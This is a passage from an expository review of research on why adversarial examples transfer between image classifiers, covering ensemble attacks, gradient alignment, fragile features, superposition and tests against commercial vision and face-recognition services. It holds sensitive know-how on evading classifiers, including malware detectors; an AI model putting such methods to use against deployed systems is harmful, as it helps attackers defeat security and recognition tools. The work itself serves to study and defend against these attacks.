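| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% | 81% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 95% | 95% |

The untargeted ensemble attack reduced every held-out model's accuracy to 6% or less. The targeted attack succeeded less often, at rates of 11% to 46%, but these are many times the rates for any single surrogate at the same distortion, so larger distortion does not explain the gain.

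The targeted attack worked best against the three ResNets, and when each was held out, the ensemble still included the other two. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no similar model in the ensemble, and the attack's success rates against them were 24% and 11%. An attacker who knows nothing about the target's design should expect a rate closer to those two.

Even the models inside the ensemble did not always give the chosen label. They did so for 63% to 99% of the images, depending on the model. The objective rewards a high average probability, which is possible even when one surrogate gives the chosen label a low probability. If three surrogates give it a probability of 0.95 and the fourth gives it 0.05, the average is still 0.725.

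The ensemble attack also needed many steps to produce a chosen label. When the team took a single large step along the combined gradient, the held-out model gave that label for at most 1% of images.

### What Clarifai returned

Clarifai returns several descriptive labels per image, and its vocabulary differs from ImageNet's, so the team could not score the labels automatically by matching them to the intended ones and judged them by eye. They first submitted the 100 original photographs and found the labels correct. They then submitted 400 adversarial images: 100 untargeted and 100 targeted ones made on VGG-16 alone, and the same numbers made on an ensemble of every model except ResNet-152.

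For the untargeted images they reported only that most transferred, without a figure. For the targeted images they gave these counts:

| Surrogate | RMSD | Labels irrelevant to the true content | Labels close to the chosen one |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 23.6 | 57% | 2% |
| Ensemble of four | 30.7 | 76% | 18% |

In one successful attack, the target label for a picture of a pug was "sea lion", and Clarifai labeled the picture "sea seal" and "ocean". In another, it labeled a picture of a viaduct "window" and "wall".

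The rise from 57% to 76% is weak evidence for the ensemble, because its images were more distorted and distortion alone causes errors. On GoogLeNet, random noise produced an error rate of 33% at an RMSD of 23.6 and 45% at 28. The team didn't test Clarifai on images with only random noise added, so we can't tell how many of its mistakes such noise would have caused. Some of the wrong labels also seem to be responses to the distortion. Clarifai labelled a water buffalo, whose target was "rugby ball", as "print", "illustration" and "art", and a mongoose as "shape" and "abstract". These labels could reasonably describe a photograph covered in artificial texture.

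The rise from 2% to 18% is better evidence. Random noise might stop a service from labelling a pug correctly, but it is very unlikely to make the service label it a seal, and it never produced the chosen label on the five public models. Deciding which labels counted as "close" was still subjective, and the people deciding knew which label they hoped to get. The 2% may also understate what one surrogate can do, since VGG-16 was a poor surrogate for targeted attacks in later tests by Zhao and colleagues.

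For a company that keeps its model secret, the Clarifai result was in one respect more worrying than the digit experiments, because the attackers needed neither the training data nor a long series of queries that the company might have noticed. But the changes to the images were large, and most attempts to obtain a particular label failed.

### Perpendicular gradients and neighbouring boundaries

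If models learn similar weights, as Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed, their gradients should point in similar directions. Liu and colleagues tested this by computing the gradient of each of their five networks for each photograph, then taking the cosine of the angle between each pair of gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The averages were between 0.01 and 0.04, so the gradients were almost perpendicular, even among the three ResNets.

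The models' gradients were almost perpendicular but still had a little in common, though far less than the similar-weights explanation requires. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for these networks, has 150,528 values. Two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude, and it is as often negative as positive. The measured averages were all positive and several times larger.

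The team suspected that these angles also explain why a single step on the ensemble did poorly. If four gradients are perpendicular and equally long, their sum lies at 60 degrees to each, so a small step along the sum is only half as effective against each surrogate as an equally long step along that surrogate's own gradient.

To see how attacks could transfer despite this, the team mapped how the five models labelled altered versions of one photograph, of an anemone fish. They altered the photograph along two perpendicular directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random one, and recorded each model's label for every combination of the two. In all five maps, the correctly labelled points formed a limited region around the photograph, and the edges of the five regions lay close together. Each region was narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. A long enough step along that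 gradient therefore left the correct region of every model, including those whose own gradients pointed elsewhere.

The two findings are compatible because a gradient gives the slope at the photograph itself, while the position of the boundary depends on how the model behaves over the whole distance to it. Later experiments tried to explain why the models' boundaries lie so close together. The maps also fit the earlier result that tiny changes rarely transfer, because VGG-16's correct region had a small hole that the other models' regions lacked, and an image inside the hole fools only VGG-16.

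However, a longer step along the gradient is not always better. For one photograph, the team moved steadily along VGG-16's gradient and tracked ResNet-152's prediction. The prediction became wrong early, then right again, and switched more than once before staying wrong.

The maps are also consistent with targeted attacks being difficult. Far from the photograph, the models, even the ResNets, gave the same point different labels. Each model's map contained at most 21 of the 1,000 labels, so an attack confined to that plane could not have reached the rest. In a second set of maps, one direction pointed towards a targeted example made using every model except ResNet-101. The areas with the chosen label matched well across those four surrogates. ResNet-101's area was in nearly the same place but much smaller.

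These maps all come from a single photograph, but the models also made some of the same mistakes across the full set of photographs. When two of the five models both misclassified an untargeted example made on VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, depending on the pair. That is far more than chance, since there are 999 possible wrong labels. Some of the agreement may again come from visible texture, because the most common wrong label for four of the five models was "jigsaw puzzle".

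## Experiments on why attacks transfer

Liu and colleagues found in 2016 that attacks transfer between image-classification networks whose gradients are almost perpendicular. Demontis and colleagues derived how much the angle between two models' gradients should affect transfer, and tested the prediction on classifiers of digits and Android apps. Other researchers investigated whether attacks transfer because the training data leads separately trained models to rely on the same weak signals.

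### How much loss a transferred attack adds

For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss changes almost linearly:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · ∇ℓ(x)

The added loss is therefore the dot product of the perturbation and the target's gradient, written g below. Suppose the budget ε limits the overall length of the perturbation. A white-box attacker moves straight along g and adds ε‖g‖ to the loss. An attacker with a surrogate moves along the surrogate's gradient ĝ instead, so δ = ε · ĝ/‖ĝ‖, and the target's loss rises by

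Δℓ = ε · (ĝ · g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ ≤ ε · ‖g‖

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The right-hand side is the white-box result, which the transferred attack reaches only if the gradients point the same way.

Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4) and the surrogate's is (4, 3). Both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. With a perturbation of length ε = 0.1, the white-box attack adds 0.50 to the loss and the transferred attack adds 0.48. If the cosine were 0.1, the transferred attack would add only 0.05, and the attacker would need a perturbation ten times as long to match the white-box attack.

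When the budget limits each input separately, as in the sign method, the attacker gains the size of each entry of g whose sign the surrogate gets right and loses the size of each entry whose sign it gets wrong. In the four-input malware detector described earlier, the entries had sizes 2, 1, 3 and 2, and the surrogate had the wrong sign for only the last. The transferred attack therefore had (2 + 1 + 3 − 2)/8, or half, of the white-box effect.

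Demontis and colleagues draw three factors from this analysis:

- **The size of the target's gradient.** A target with a large gradient is easier to attack from any surrogate. Regularisation, a training penalty that favours smoother functions, tends to make the gradient smaller.
- **Alignment.** This is the cosine in the formula. It depends on the pair of models, so it can rank surrogates for a given target.
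- **The variability of the surrogate's loss.** This is how much the surrogate's loss at a given input would vary if the attacker trained the surrogate on other samples of the same kind of data: V = E[ℓ̂²] − E[ℓ̂]², averaged over training sets.

The formula describes one small step and leaves out variability, which matters because real attacks take many steps uphill on the surrogate's loss. If that loss is bumpy, the attack can stop at a peak that exists only because of the surrogate's particular training sample, and the target probably has no peak there.

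The formula also helps explain why transfer can work better in one direction than the other. The cosine is the same both ways and the length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, but the result still depends on the length of the target's gradient, which can change when the two models swap roles. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (Adam, Smirnov and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference in gradient length to explain lopsided transfer between two models of the same architecture.

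### Tests on digits and Android apps

For the digit test, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the target and the surrogate on separate sets of 5,900 images each, and the attacker never queried the target. They used six learning methods: linear and non-linear support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (another linear method), neural networks and random forests, in which many decision trees vote. They trained a more complex and a less complex classifier with each method, mostly by varying the regularisation, and repeated the experiment ten times.

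Random forests have no gradient, so they served only as targets. For each of the other five methods, the less complex version had smaller gradients, was harder to fool with a white-box attack, and was the better surrogate on average. The p-values were all below 0.01, which with ten repetitions means that the result was in the same direction every time. They do not measure how large the advantage was.

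Gradient size is comparable only between models trained with the same method. The more complex logistic regression had the largest gradients of all the models but was not the most vulnerable.

The attacker needed little data. Surrogates trained on 1,180 images of digits, a fifth of the total, produced attacks that worked about as well as those from surrogates trained on all 5,900.

To test alignment, the team compared the cosine for each pair of models with the ratio of the target's error under the transferred attack to its error under the white-box attack. The correlation was statistically significant. An attacker cannot use this correlation directly, because computing the cosine requires the target's gradient.

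Random forests were easy to attack on the digits. In one tree, a rule checked whether a single pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack crossed that threshold by raising the pixel from 0 to 0.028. The attack changed nearly every pixel a little, so it was likely to cross a threshold like this in every tree.

The malware test used DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. It describes each app by about a million yes-or-no features, such as the permissions the app requests and any suspicious web addresses in its code. The team kept the 5,000 most informative features, which lowered the detection rate by only 2% on average. They trained on 30,000 apps and attacked 1,000 malicious ones, adding up to 30 features to each and removing none. An attack succeeded if the detector, set to flag at most 0.5% of legitimate apps, failed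 to flag the altered app.

Less complex targets were again harder to fool with white-box attacks (p below 0.01 for all five methods). Attacks built on less complex surrogates again transferred better, with p below 0.01 for three methods and 0.02 for logistic regression and neural networks, where the effect appeared in nine of ten repetitions. Random forests resisted attacks much better than they had on digits, because an attack that changes at most 30 features rarely affects every tree.

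These are correlations, but other teams have changed the alignment deliberately. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) trained versions of the ImageNet network VGG-16 with a penalty for gradients similar to a source model's. Without the penalty, the gradients were strongly correlated. As the penalty reduced this correlation, attacks from the source model worked less well, and robustness to one PGD attack rose by 67%. Adam and colleagues also reduced transfer by training pairs of models together. In tests with the small network LeNet, *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that the cosine predicted transfer between variants of a defence almost perfectly.

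Some further evidence supports the advice to use a simple surrogate. On CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs used in earlier tests, *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that attacks transferred much better from surrogates trained less than usual than from fully trained ones. This fits the variability explanation if shorter training leaves the loss smoother.

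### How many directions two models share

The formula covers one adversarial direction per model, but an image can have many. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues counted how many mutually perpendicular directions fool one model and how many of those also fool another.

Their method relies on a geometric fact. Suppose the full budget, spent along the gradient, raises the loss by ε‖g‖, and a smaller rise γ is enough to cause an error. Let α = γ/(ε‖g‖) be the share of the maximum that the attacker needs. A perturbation of full length gives that share if its cosine with the gradient is at least α. In a space with d dimensions, the largest number of perpendicular directions that meet this condition is

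k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

There is one such direction if an attack needs all of the available rise, and there are 25 if it needs only a fifth. The team did not know γ in advance, so they tried several values and kept the one that gave the most successful perturbations.

They applied this to two pairs of networks trained on MNIST digits, with perturbations of length up to 5. They also tested random mixtures of the directions they had found, to see whether the whole space between those directions was adversarial.

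| Networks | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the target | Random mixtures that fool the surrogate | Random mixtures that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The direction counts are averages per image. The two fully connected networks shared about 25 of 784 dimensions, but the convolutional networks, which suit images better, shared only about two. The large shared space may therefore be due partly to using simple networks on an easy task.

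On DREBIN, where perpendicular steps are hard to define, the team split the most influential features into separate groups of at most ten and flipped one group at a time. An average of 42 groups fooled the surrogate, and 22 of these also fooled the target.

They then measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries, which Liu and colleagues had mapped for only one photograph. Moving from a digit in the adversarial direction, they reached the surrogate's boundary after an average distance of 1.64, and the target's boundary was 0.32 from the surrogate's. An attack of length 5 easily crosses both. Adversarial training of the target increased the gap to 0.63, which is still small enough for the same attack to cross both boundaries easily.

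The boundaries were also close together in random directions and along lines towards real digits of another class. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to the boundary. The gaps were much larger for attacks computed on a support vector machine, which the team attributed to how their implementation handled ten classes.

Some of this similarity comes from the data. The team averaged all the 3s and all the 7s, and shifted each digit a distance of 4 along the line from its own class's average towards the other's. This attack uses no model's gradient, yet it fooled every model they tried:

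| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

They proved that the shift must fool a model on at least some inputs if the model meets two conditions. The model must separate the classes roughly along the line between their averages, and its internal features must preserve that direction closely enough. All the models except the convolutional network met both conditions. The same kind of shift also worked on DREBIN, where changing an average of fewer than ten of the 1,000 features cut accuracy from above 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

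### A dataset on which attacks do not transfer

Transfer is not inevitable, even between two models that are accurate on the same task and easy to fool with white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues stated the hypothesis that adversarial examples made on one such model will transfer to the other, and built a dataset for which it is false.

They began with a linear and a quadratic model that told 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy. Attacks transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. They then altered two pixels in the centre of every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s.

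Neither pixel predicts the digit by itself, so the change does not affect a linear model, which only adds up weighted pixels. A quadratic model can also multiply pixels, and the product of these two predicts the class perfectly because it is negative for every 3 and positive for every 7.

Both models were still easy to fool after training on the altered images, but with different attacks. Ordinary gradient attacks fooled the linear model, while changing the signs of the centre pixels was enough to fool the quadratic model. Neither attack worked on the other model, so the attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both.

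The counterexample shows that the hypothesis does not always hold. A target can be weak against white-box attacks and still resist attacks from a surrogate if the two models rely on different signals. But the experiment needed an artificial signal that one kind of model could not use, and the team left open whether any real dataset has a similar property. The protection would also presumably disappear if the attacker chose a quadratic surrogate, which would learn the same product.

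### Predictive but fragile features

Most real classifiers seem to rely on some of the same signals. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of these signals are real patterns in the data that people do not notice.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, so that its sign tends to match the class. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker changes each input in the worst way the budget allows. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is fragile ("non-robust" in their terms).

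Suppose a feature f measures a faint texture and averages +0.1 in pictures of dogs and −0.1 in pictures of cats. It is useful because it helps tell the two apart. If an attacker can shift f by 0.3 in either direction without visibly changing the picture, the average becomes −0.2 for dogs and +0.2 for cats, and the texture now indicates the wrong animal. Ordinary training favors any feature that improves accuracy, including this one. Two models trained on similar pictures are therefore likely to learn it separately, and an attack that reverses it will fool both.

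To test whether adversarial perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, choose another class and perturb the image slightly until the classifier assigns it to that class.
3. Relabel the image with that class. A picture that still looks like a dog may now carry the label "cat".
4. Train a new classifier on the relabelled images only.
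5. Test it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. If the perturbations were meaningless noise that happened to exploit the first classifier, the new one should learn nothing of use about real images. In fact it did far better than the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10. The team also used Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet:

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
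|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a class fixed by the true one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is more convincing, even though its accuracy is lower. When the new label is random, it is unrelated to the picture's visible content, but some visible features of the new class might leak into the perturbation and help the classifier a little. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such leakage could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. When every dog gets the same wrong label, the classifier learns from the visible content to give dogs that label. Correct answers on the test set then have to come from the perturbations, despite the visible content.

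The team linked this to transfer by training five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from those images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This fits the idea that both results depend on shared fragile features, though five architectures are a small sample.

### Adversarial examples built not to transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, accepted that standard attacks exploit such features but showed that other adversarial examples do not. The method turns the ensemble attack around. It looks for an image x′ that the attacked network f assigns to a chosen class t, while ten other networks f₁, …, f₁₀ still give the correct class y:

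minimise L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

All eleven networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. Nakkiran then tested the images on a newly trained ResNet-18 that the attack had not used. At a budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD made the attacked network predict the chosen class for 99.6% of images and the new network for 52.1%. The modified attack succeeded for 98.6% of images on the attacked network but only 0.8% on the new one.

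Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment, shifting each label to the next class in the list. A classifier trained on the PGD images got 23.7% of ordinary test images right. A classifier trained on the images built not to transfer got 2.5% right and gave the shifted label for 75.9%. It had learned to match the visible objects to the shifted labels, so it had learned almost nothing about the real classes from the perturbations.

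A second demonstration used data with no fragile features. The images were all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and a tenth had the wrong label. A linear classifier can sort them correctly even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images misclassified almost all test images after a change of 0.01 per pixel. It had been robust after one pass through the data and became fragile while memorising the wrong labels.

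Ilyas and colleagues responded that they had never claimed that fragile features cause all adversarial examples. They also argued that Nakkiran's result strengthens their explanation of transfer, because a new classifier trained on the images that did not transfer learned nothing from them. That seems right. Nakkiran's result refutes the view that every adversarial example exploits a real pattern in the data, but it supports the narrower claim that adversarial examples that transfer usually exploit one.

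How often an attack exploits a model-specific weakness depends on the perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested the successful examples on four copies trained from different random starting points. They measured how far each perturbation moved the copies' average prediction, as a fraction of the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A perturbation that moved it by less than a tenth of that difference exploited a weakness largely specific to the attacked network.

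| Budget | Share of successful examples below a tenth |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

This helps to explain why very small perturbations transferred so badly in the earlier experiments. The smallest change that fools a network often exploits a quirk of that network, while larger changes affect patterns that the copies also use. Attacks that rely on such quirks are also easily disrupted. When Crawford and colleagues deliberately built examples that did not transfer and then slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured them, the attacked network returned to the correct label about 86% of the time. Ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time after the same changes.

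The copies all had the same architecture and training data as the attacked network. The 0.2% therefore does not mean that almost every attack at 8/255 would transfer to an unfamiliar model.

Crawford and colleagues also trained a network with a method that avoids sharp peaks and valleys in the loss. At 1/255, the share of model-specific examples fell from 64.3% to 27.8%. This fits the variability factor of Demontis and colleagues, since a smoother surrogate has fewer quirks for an attack to exploit.

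### Features that share directions inside a network

The fragile-features account describes what models have in common but doesn't explain how a network becomes so sensitive to those features. One theory attributes the sensitivity to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features cannot all have perpendicular directions, so activating one also slightly activates others. Elhage and colleagues proposed the link to adversarial examples in 2022 and demonstrated it in toy models. Two studies from 2025 build on their work.

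If a layer's activity is h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction (with length 1), then reading out feature j gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The sum is interference, which is usually small because few features are active at once. But an attacker can activate many of them together. If 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the readout rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as if feature j itself were fully activated.

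Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether this can produce transfer. They trained toy networks to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input, after squeezing the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The attacks PGD found closely matched those calculated from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

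The experiments then varied how often evidence for different classes appeared together. Without correlations, networks trained from different starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When each class appeared together with one partner, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

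Two networks can share an arrangement even if one is a rotated version of the other, because a rotation leaves all the overlaps unchanged. The best attack on the input is then identical for both. (An attack applied directly to the internal activity has no such guarantee, and *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) finds that such attacks do not transfer.)

The evidence for real images is less direct, because the transfer rates come only from the toy networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on four sets of small images and found that networks with different starting points developed similar overlaps between classes, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. The overlaps also predicted which other classes an attack would affect, but on CIFAR-10 the strength of this relationship fell from a correlation of 0.89 when the last layer had two dimensions to 0.16 when it had ten,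 one for each class. The team claims that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, but not that it is the only cause.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further, suggesting that superposition may be the main cause. They argue that it would also explain the relabelling experiment, because an attack that works through interference activates combinations of features useful for recognising real images. Their experiments test robustness rather than transfer. In toy networks, more superposition made attacks easier, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not measure superposition directly in a ResNet-18, so they used an indirect sign of it.

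### Nearly perpendicular gradients in large networks

Liu and colleagues measured average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of different ImageNet networks. According to the transfer formula, an attack built on one network should therefore add only 1% to 4% as much loss to another as a white-box attack would. The attacker would need 25 to 100 times the white-box budget to add the same loss, yet the untargeted attacks succeeded 61% to 95% of the time.

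Those attacks did use far more than the white-box budget, which is part of the answer. The perturbations that transferred were about 14 to 19 times as large as others that had already fooled the surrogate on every image, and even those smaller ones may have been larger than necessary. The formula also describes one small step, whereas the attack took 100 steps and recomputed the gradient at each one.

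Gradients can also share a useful amount of structure even when the cosine between them is small. Suppose each network's gradient has length 1 and is the sum of a part common to all networks and a private part, with the private parts perpendicular to one another and to the shared part. The cosine between two gradients is then the square of the shared part's length, so a cosine of 0.04 means the shared part is 0.2 long, a fifth of the gradient's length.

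Averaging the gradients of several surrogates keeps the part they share and shrinks the parts specific to each one. With four surrogates, the cosine between the average and an unseen network's gradient is 0.04/√(0.04 + 0.96/4), or about 0.08, compared with 0.04 for one surrogate. This simple model gives one reason ensembles help, and it shows that networks could share fragile features even though their gradients are nearly perpendicular. It does not show that the shared part consists of fragile features.

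Later measurements gave similar cosines. In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), the average cosine between the surrogates and the unseen networks was 0.024 with a standard ensemble attack and 0.032 with an improved one. To first order, the higher cosine means a third more added loss for the same budget and gradient size.

The best evidence for the fragile-features account comes from similar networks. Nakkiran's PGD attack produced the chosen class on a second ResNet-18 for 52.1% of CIFAR-10 images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran a targeted PGD attack from a ResNet-50 against three ImageNet networks of other designs. It never produced the chosen class, even at twice the budget, and their untargeted version at 4/255 had an average success rate of 2.8%. Networks of different designs may learn different fragile features, or combine the same ones differently.

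Attacks transfer better between networks that have more in common. *Defense That Attacks* reports strong transfer between smaller and larger versions of the same design, such as EfficientNet-B0 and B7. Mamede and colleagues suggest that shared pretraining also improves transfer between deepfake detectors, although they did not measure gradients.

Attacks can transfer poorly between networks of the same design if the networks were trained differently. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tested transfer between an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, using PGD at 4/255. Attacks made on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 0.4% of the time, and attacks in the other direction succeeded 5.6% of the time.

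With a larger budget, however, an adversarially trained surrogate can be very effective. At 16/255, PGD attacks made on an adversarially trained Swin-B transformer fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.2% for attacks made on the ordinary ResNet-50. Wang, Zheng and colleagues mapped which pixels each network was sensitive to. The maps of ordinary networks looked like noise and matched each other poorly, while those of adversarially trained networks concentrated on the pictured object.

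Fragile features are unlikely to explain that 78.5%, because adversarial training makes a network rely on them less. An attack on such a network probably has to alter sturdier features, such as the object's shape, which ordinary networks also use. This would also explain why the attack needs the larger budget.

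## Tests on commercial image and face recognition services

In 2016, Liu and colleagues submitted 400 adversarial images to Clarifai and judged the answers by eye. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, ran a far larger test on four services that label images: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. Their attacks did poorly on average. Depending on the service, between 6% and 23% of the altered photographs of objects got no correct label. LowKey, a tool that alters photographs so that face recognition services can't match them, did much better against Amazon and Microsoft. But within months of its release, Fawkes, an older tool of the same kind, failed against Microsoft's service.

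### 180 settings and four services

Mao and colleagues tested object recognition and gender classification, using 200 photographs for each task. The objects came from ten ImageNet classes. They altered each photograph in 180 ways by combining different surrogates with nine white-box attacks, which gave 36,000 adversarial images per task. Google doesn't offer gender classification, so they tested that task only on the other three services.

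Most of the surrogates were ResNets with 18, 34 or 50 layers, and the rest were VGG-16 and Inception-v3. Some ResNets had been pretrained on all of ImageNet, and others were trained from scratch. The team trained the surrogates on plain photographs, on randomly rotated and recoloured copies, or on adversarial examples. They used only about 500 photographs per object class, to imitate an attacker with limited resources. The perturbation budget was large: 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 26 of the 255 brightness steps. This leaves some visible noise, and the team describes the experiment as a stress test.

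### Scoring an answer with many labels

These services return several labels, each with a confidence score, rather than one label from a known list. Their vocabulary is much larger than the surrogate's. For a picture of a baseball, Rekognition returned "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). A test that checks only the top label would count this as a mistake, although all three labels are reasonable.

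Mao and colleagues built a dictionary for each service because its label vocabulary was unknown. They submitted the unaltered photographs of each class and selected by hand the returned labels that fitted it. Because the services return multiple labels, the researchers ignored those below a confidence threshold. They used 50% for Google and Amazon, which mostly return high scores, and 10% for Aliyun and Baidu, which give many labels low scores.

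They then computed two rates:

- The misclassification rate is the share of adversarial images for which no remaining label fits the true class.
- The matching rate is the share for which some remaining label fits the wrong class that the surrogate had assigned.

An altered image can count as matched but not as misclassified. This happens if, for example, the surrogate labels an altered baseball "weapon" and the service labels it both "baseball" and "weapon".

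Both rates include photographs that the service would have got wrong even without the attack. The dictionaries also contain some broad labels, such as "sports" for the baseball class. The team acknowledges that these broad labels make the misclassification rate too low and the matching rate too high.

### Average rates and the effect of the attack

The table gives averages over all the ResNet surrogates and all nine attacks. These averages estimate the result an attacker would get by picking a setting at random.

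| Service | Objects misclassified | Objects matched to the surrogate's wrong class | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | not offered | not offered |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

The services had similar accuracy on unaltered photographs but differed greatly under attack, and their ranking changes from column to column. Attacks least often made Aliyun miss the correct object, but it returned the surrogate's wrong class almost as often as Google did. Mao and colleagues advise against ranking the services on these figures because they used few classes and chose the thresholds themselves.

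In a linear regression on the object results, the choice of service alone explained 65% of the variation in the misclassification rate. Adding the surrogate's training and the choice of attack raised this to 90%, with almost all of the increase due to the attack. The surrogate's depth added almost nothing.

The regression coefficients imply the following misclassification rates for a ResNet trained from scratch on plain photographs. The CW2 attack, in the last column, searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen label.

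| Service | Fast gradient sign method | PGD, ten steps | CW2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 31% | 24% | 19% |
| Baidu | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Amazon | 15% | 8% | 3% |
| Aliyun | 14% | 7% | 2% |

The regression assumes that switching attacks changes the rate by the same number of points on every service. It fits well, so the assumption must be roughly right. Some settings therefore had a consistent advantage across services, although transfer was poor on average. An attacker who used the fast gradient sign method could expect an advantage on all four services without knowing anything about their models.

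### Laboratory findings that held

Single-step attacks transferred better than iterated ones, as laboratory tests had already shown. The gap was about seven percentage points on objects and two to four on gender. A single-step variant that moves towards the surrogate's least likely class also beat its iterated version. Mao and colleagues suggest that an attack transfers less well when it uses too much information about the surrogate.

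The perturbation's overall length (its ℓ2 norm) may matter more. A single sign step moves every pixel by the full budget, so it produces the longest perturbation the budget allows. Iterated attacks can move a pixel back and forth, which can leave a shorter perturbation, and attacks like CW2 are designed to keep the change small. Across the attacks, the correlation between a perturbation's length and the misclassification rate was above 0.8. The correlation between the largest change to any single pixel and the misclassification rate was at most 0.41, and that correlation disappeared once the team accounted for length.

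They tested the effect of length by using random changes instead of the gradient. They raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1, trying up to 1,000 random patterns per photograph until one fooled the surrogate. Google misclassified 39.1% of these images, Baidu 36.7%, Aliyun 25.4% and Amazon 16.5%. All four rates are higher than those implied for the fast gradient sign method, which makes changes of about the same length.

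That comparison probably makes random noise look more effective than it is. Noise is most likely to fool a surrogate on photographs that are already difficult for it, and the team found that adversarial images made from difficult photographs fool the services more often. They report no test of unselected noise on the same 200 photographs, so it is unclear how many errors in the main experiment came from noise that would have fooled any classifier.

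### Laboratory findings that failed

Demontis and colleagues found that less complex surrogates produce attacks that transfer better. Mao and colleagues measured complexity by depth and got mixed results. The 18-layer ResNet was a better surrogate than the two deeper ones for gender classification, but all three did equally well for object classification. Among VGG networks with 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers, the 16-layer one was about eight points better than the other three, which did equally well. A surrogate can also be too simple. The most complex one that Demontis and colleagues used was a two-layer network, and the same design reached only about 15% accuracy on the ten object classes.

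This is compatible with the earlier result, because Demontis and colleagues varied complexity mainly through regularisation and attributed its effect to how bumpy the surrogate's loss is, and a deeper network doesn't necessarily have a bumpier loss. Mao and colleagues didn't measure bumpiness, which would have taken a lot of computation for networks of this size. Still, an attacker who chooses a shallow network because simple surrogates are recommended may gain nothing.

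Su and colleagues reported in 2018 that attacks made on VGG networks transfer to all kinds of targets, while an attack made on any other network rarely works outside that network's family. On the commercial services, however, no family of surrogates was consistently best.

On object classification, pretraining made the surrogates about 5% more accurate and raised the matching rate by 2.0 points, but lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points. If pretraining simply made a surrogate more like the target, both rates should have risen, as they did on gender classification. The team concludes that "similarity" between surrogate and target is hard to define in a way that predicts transfer.

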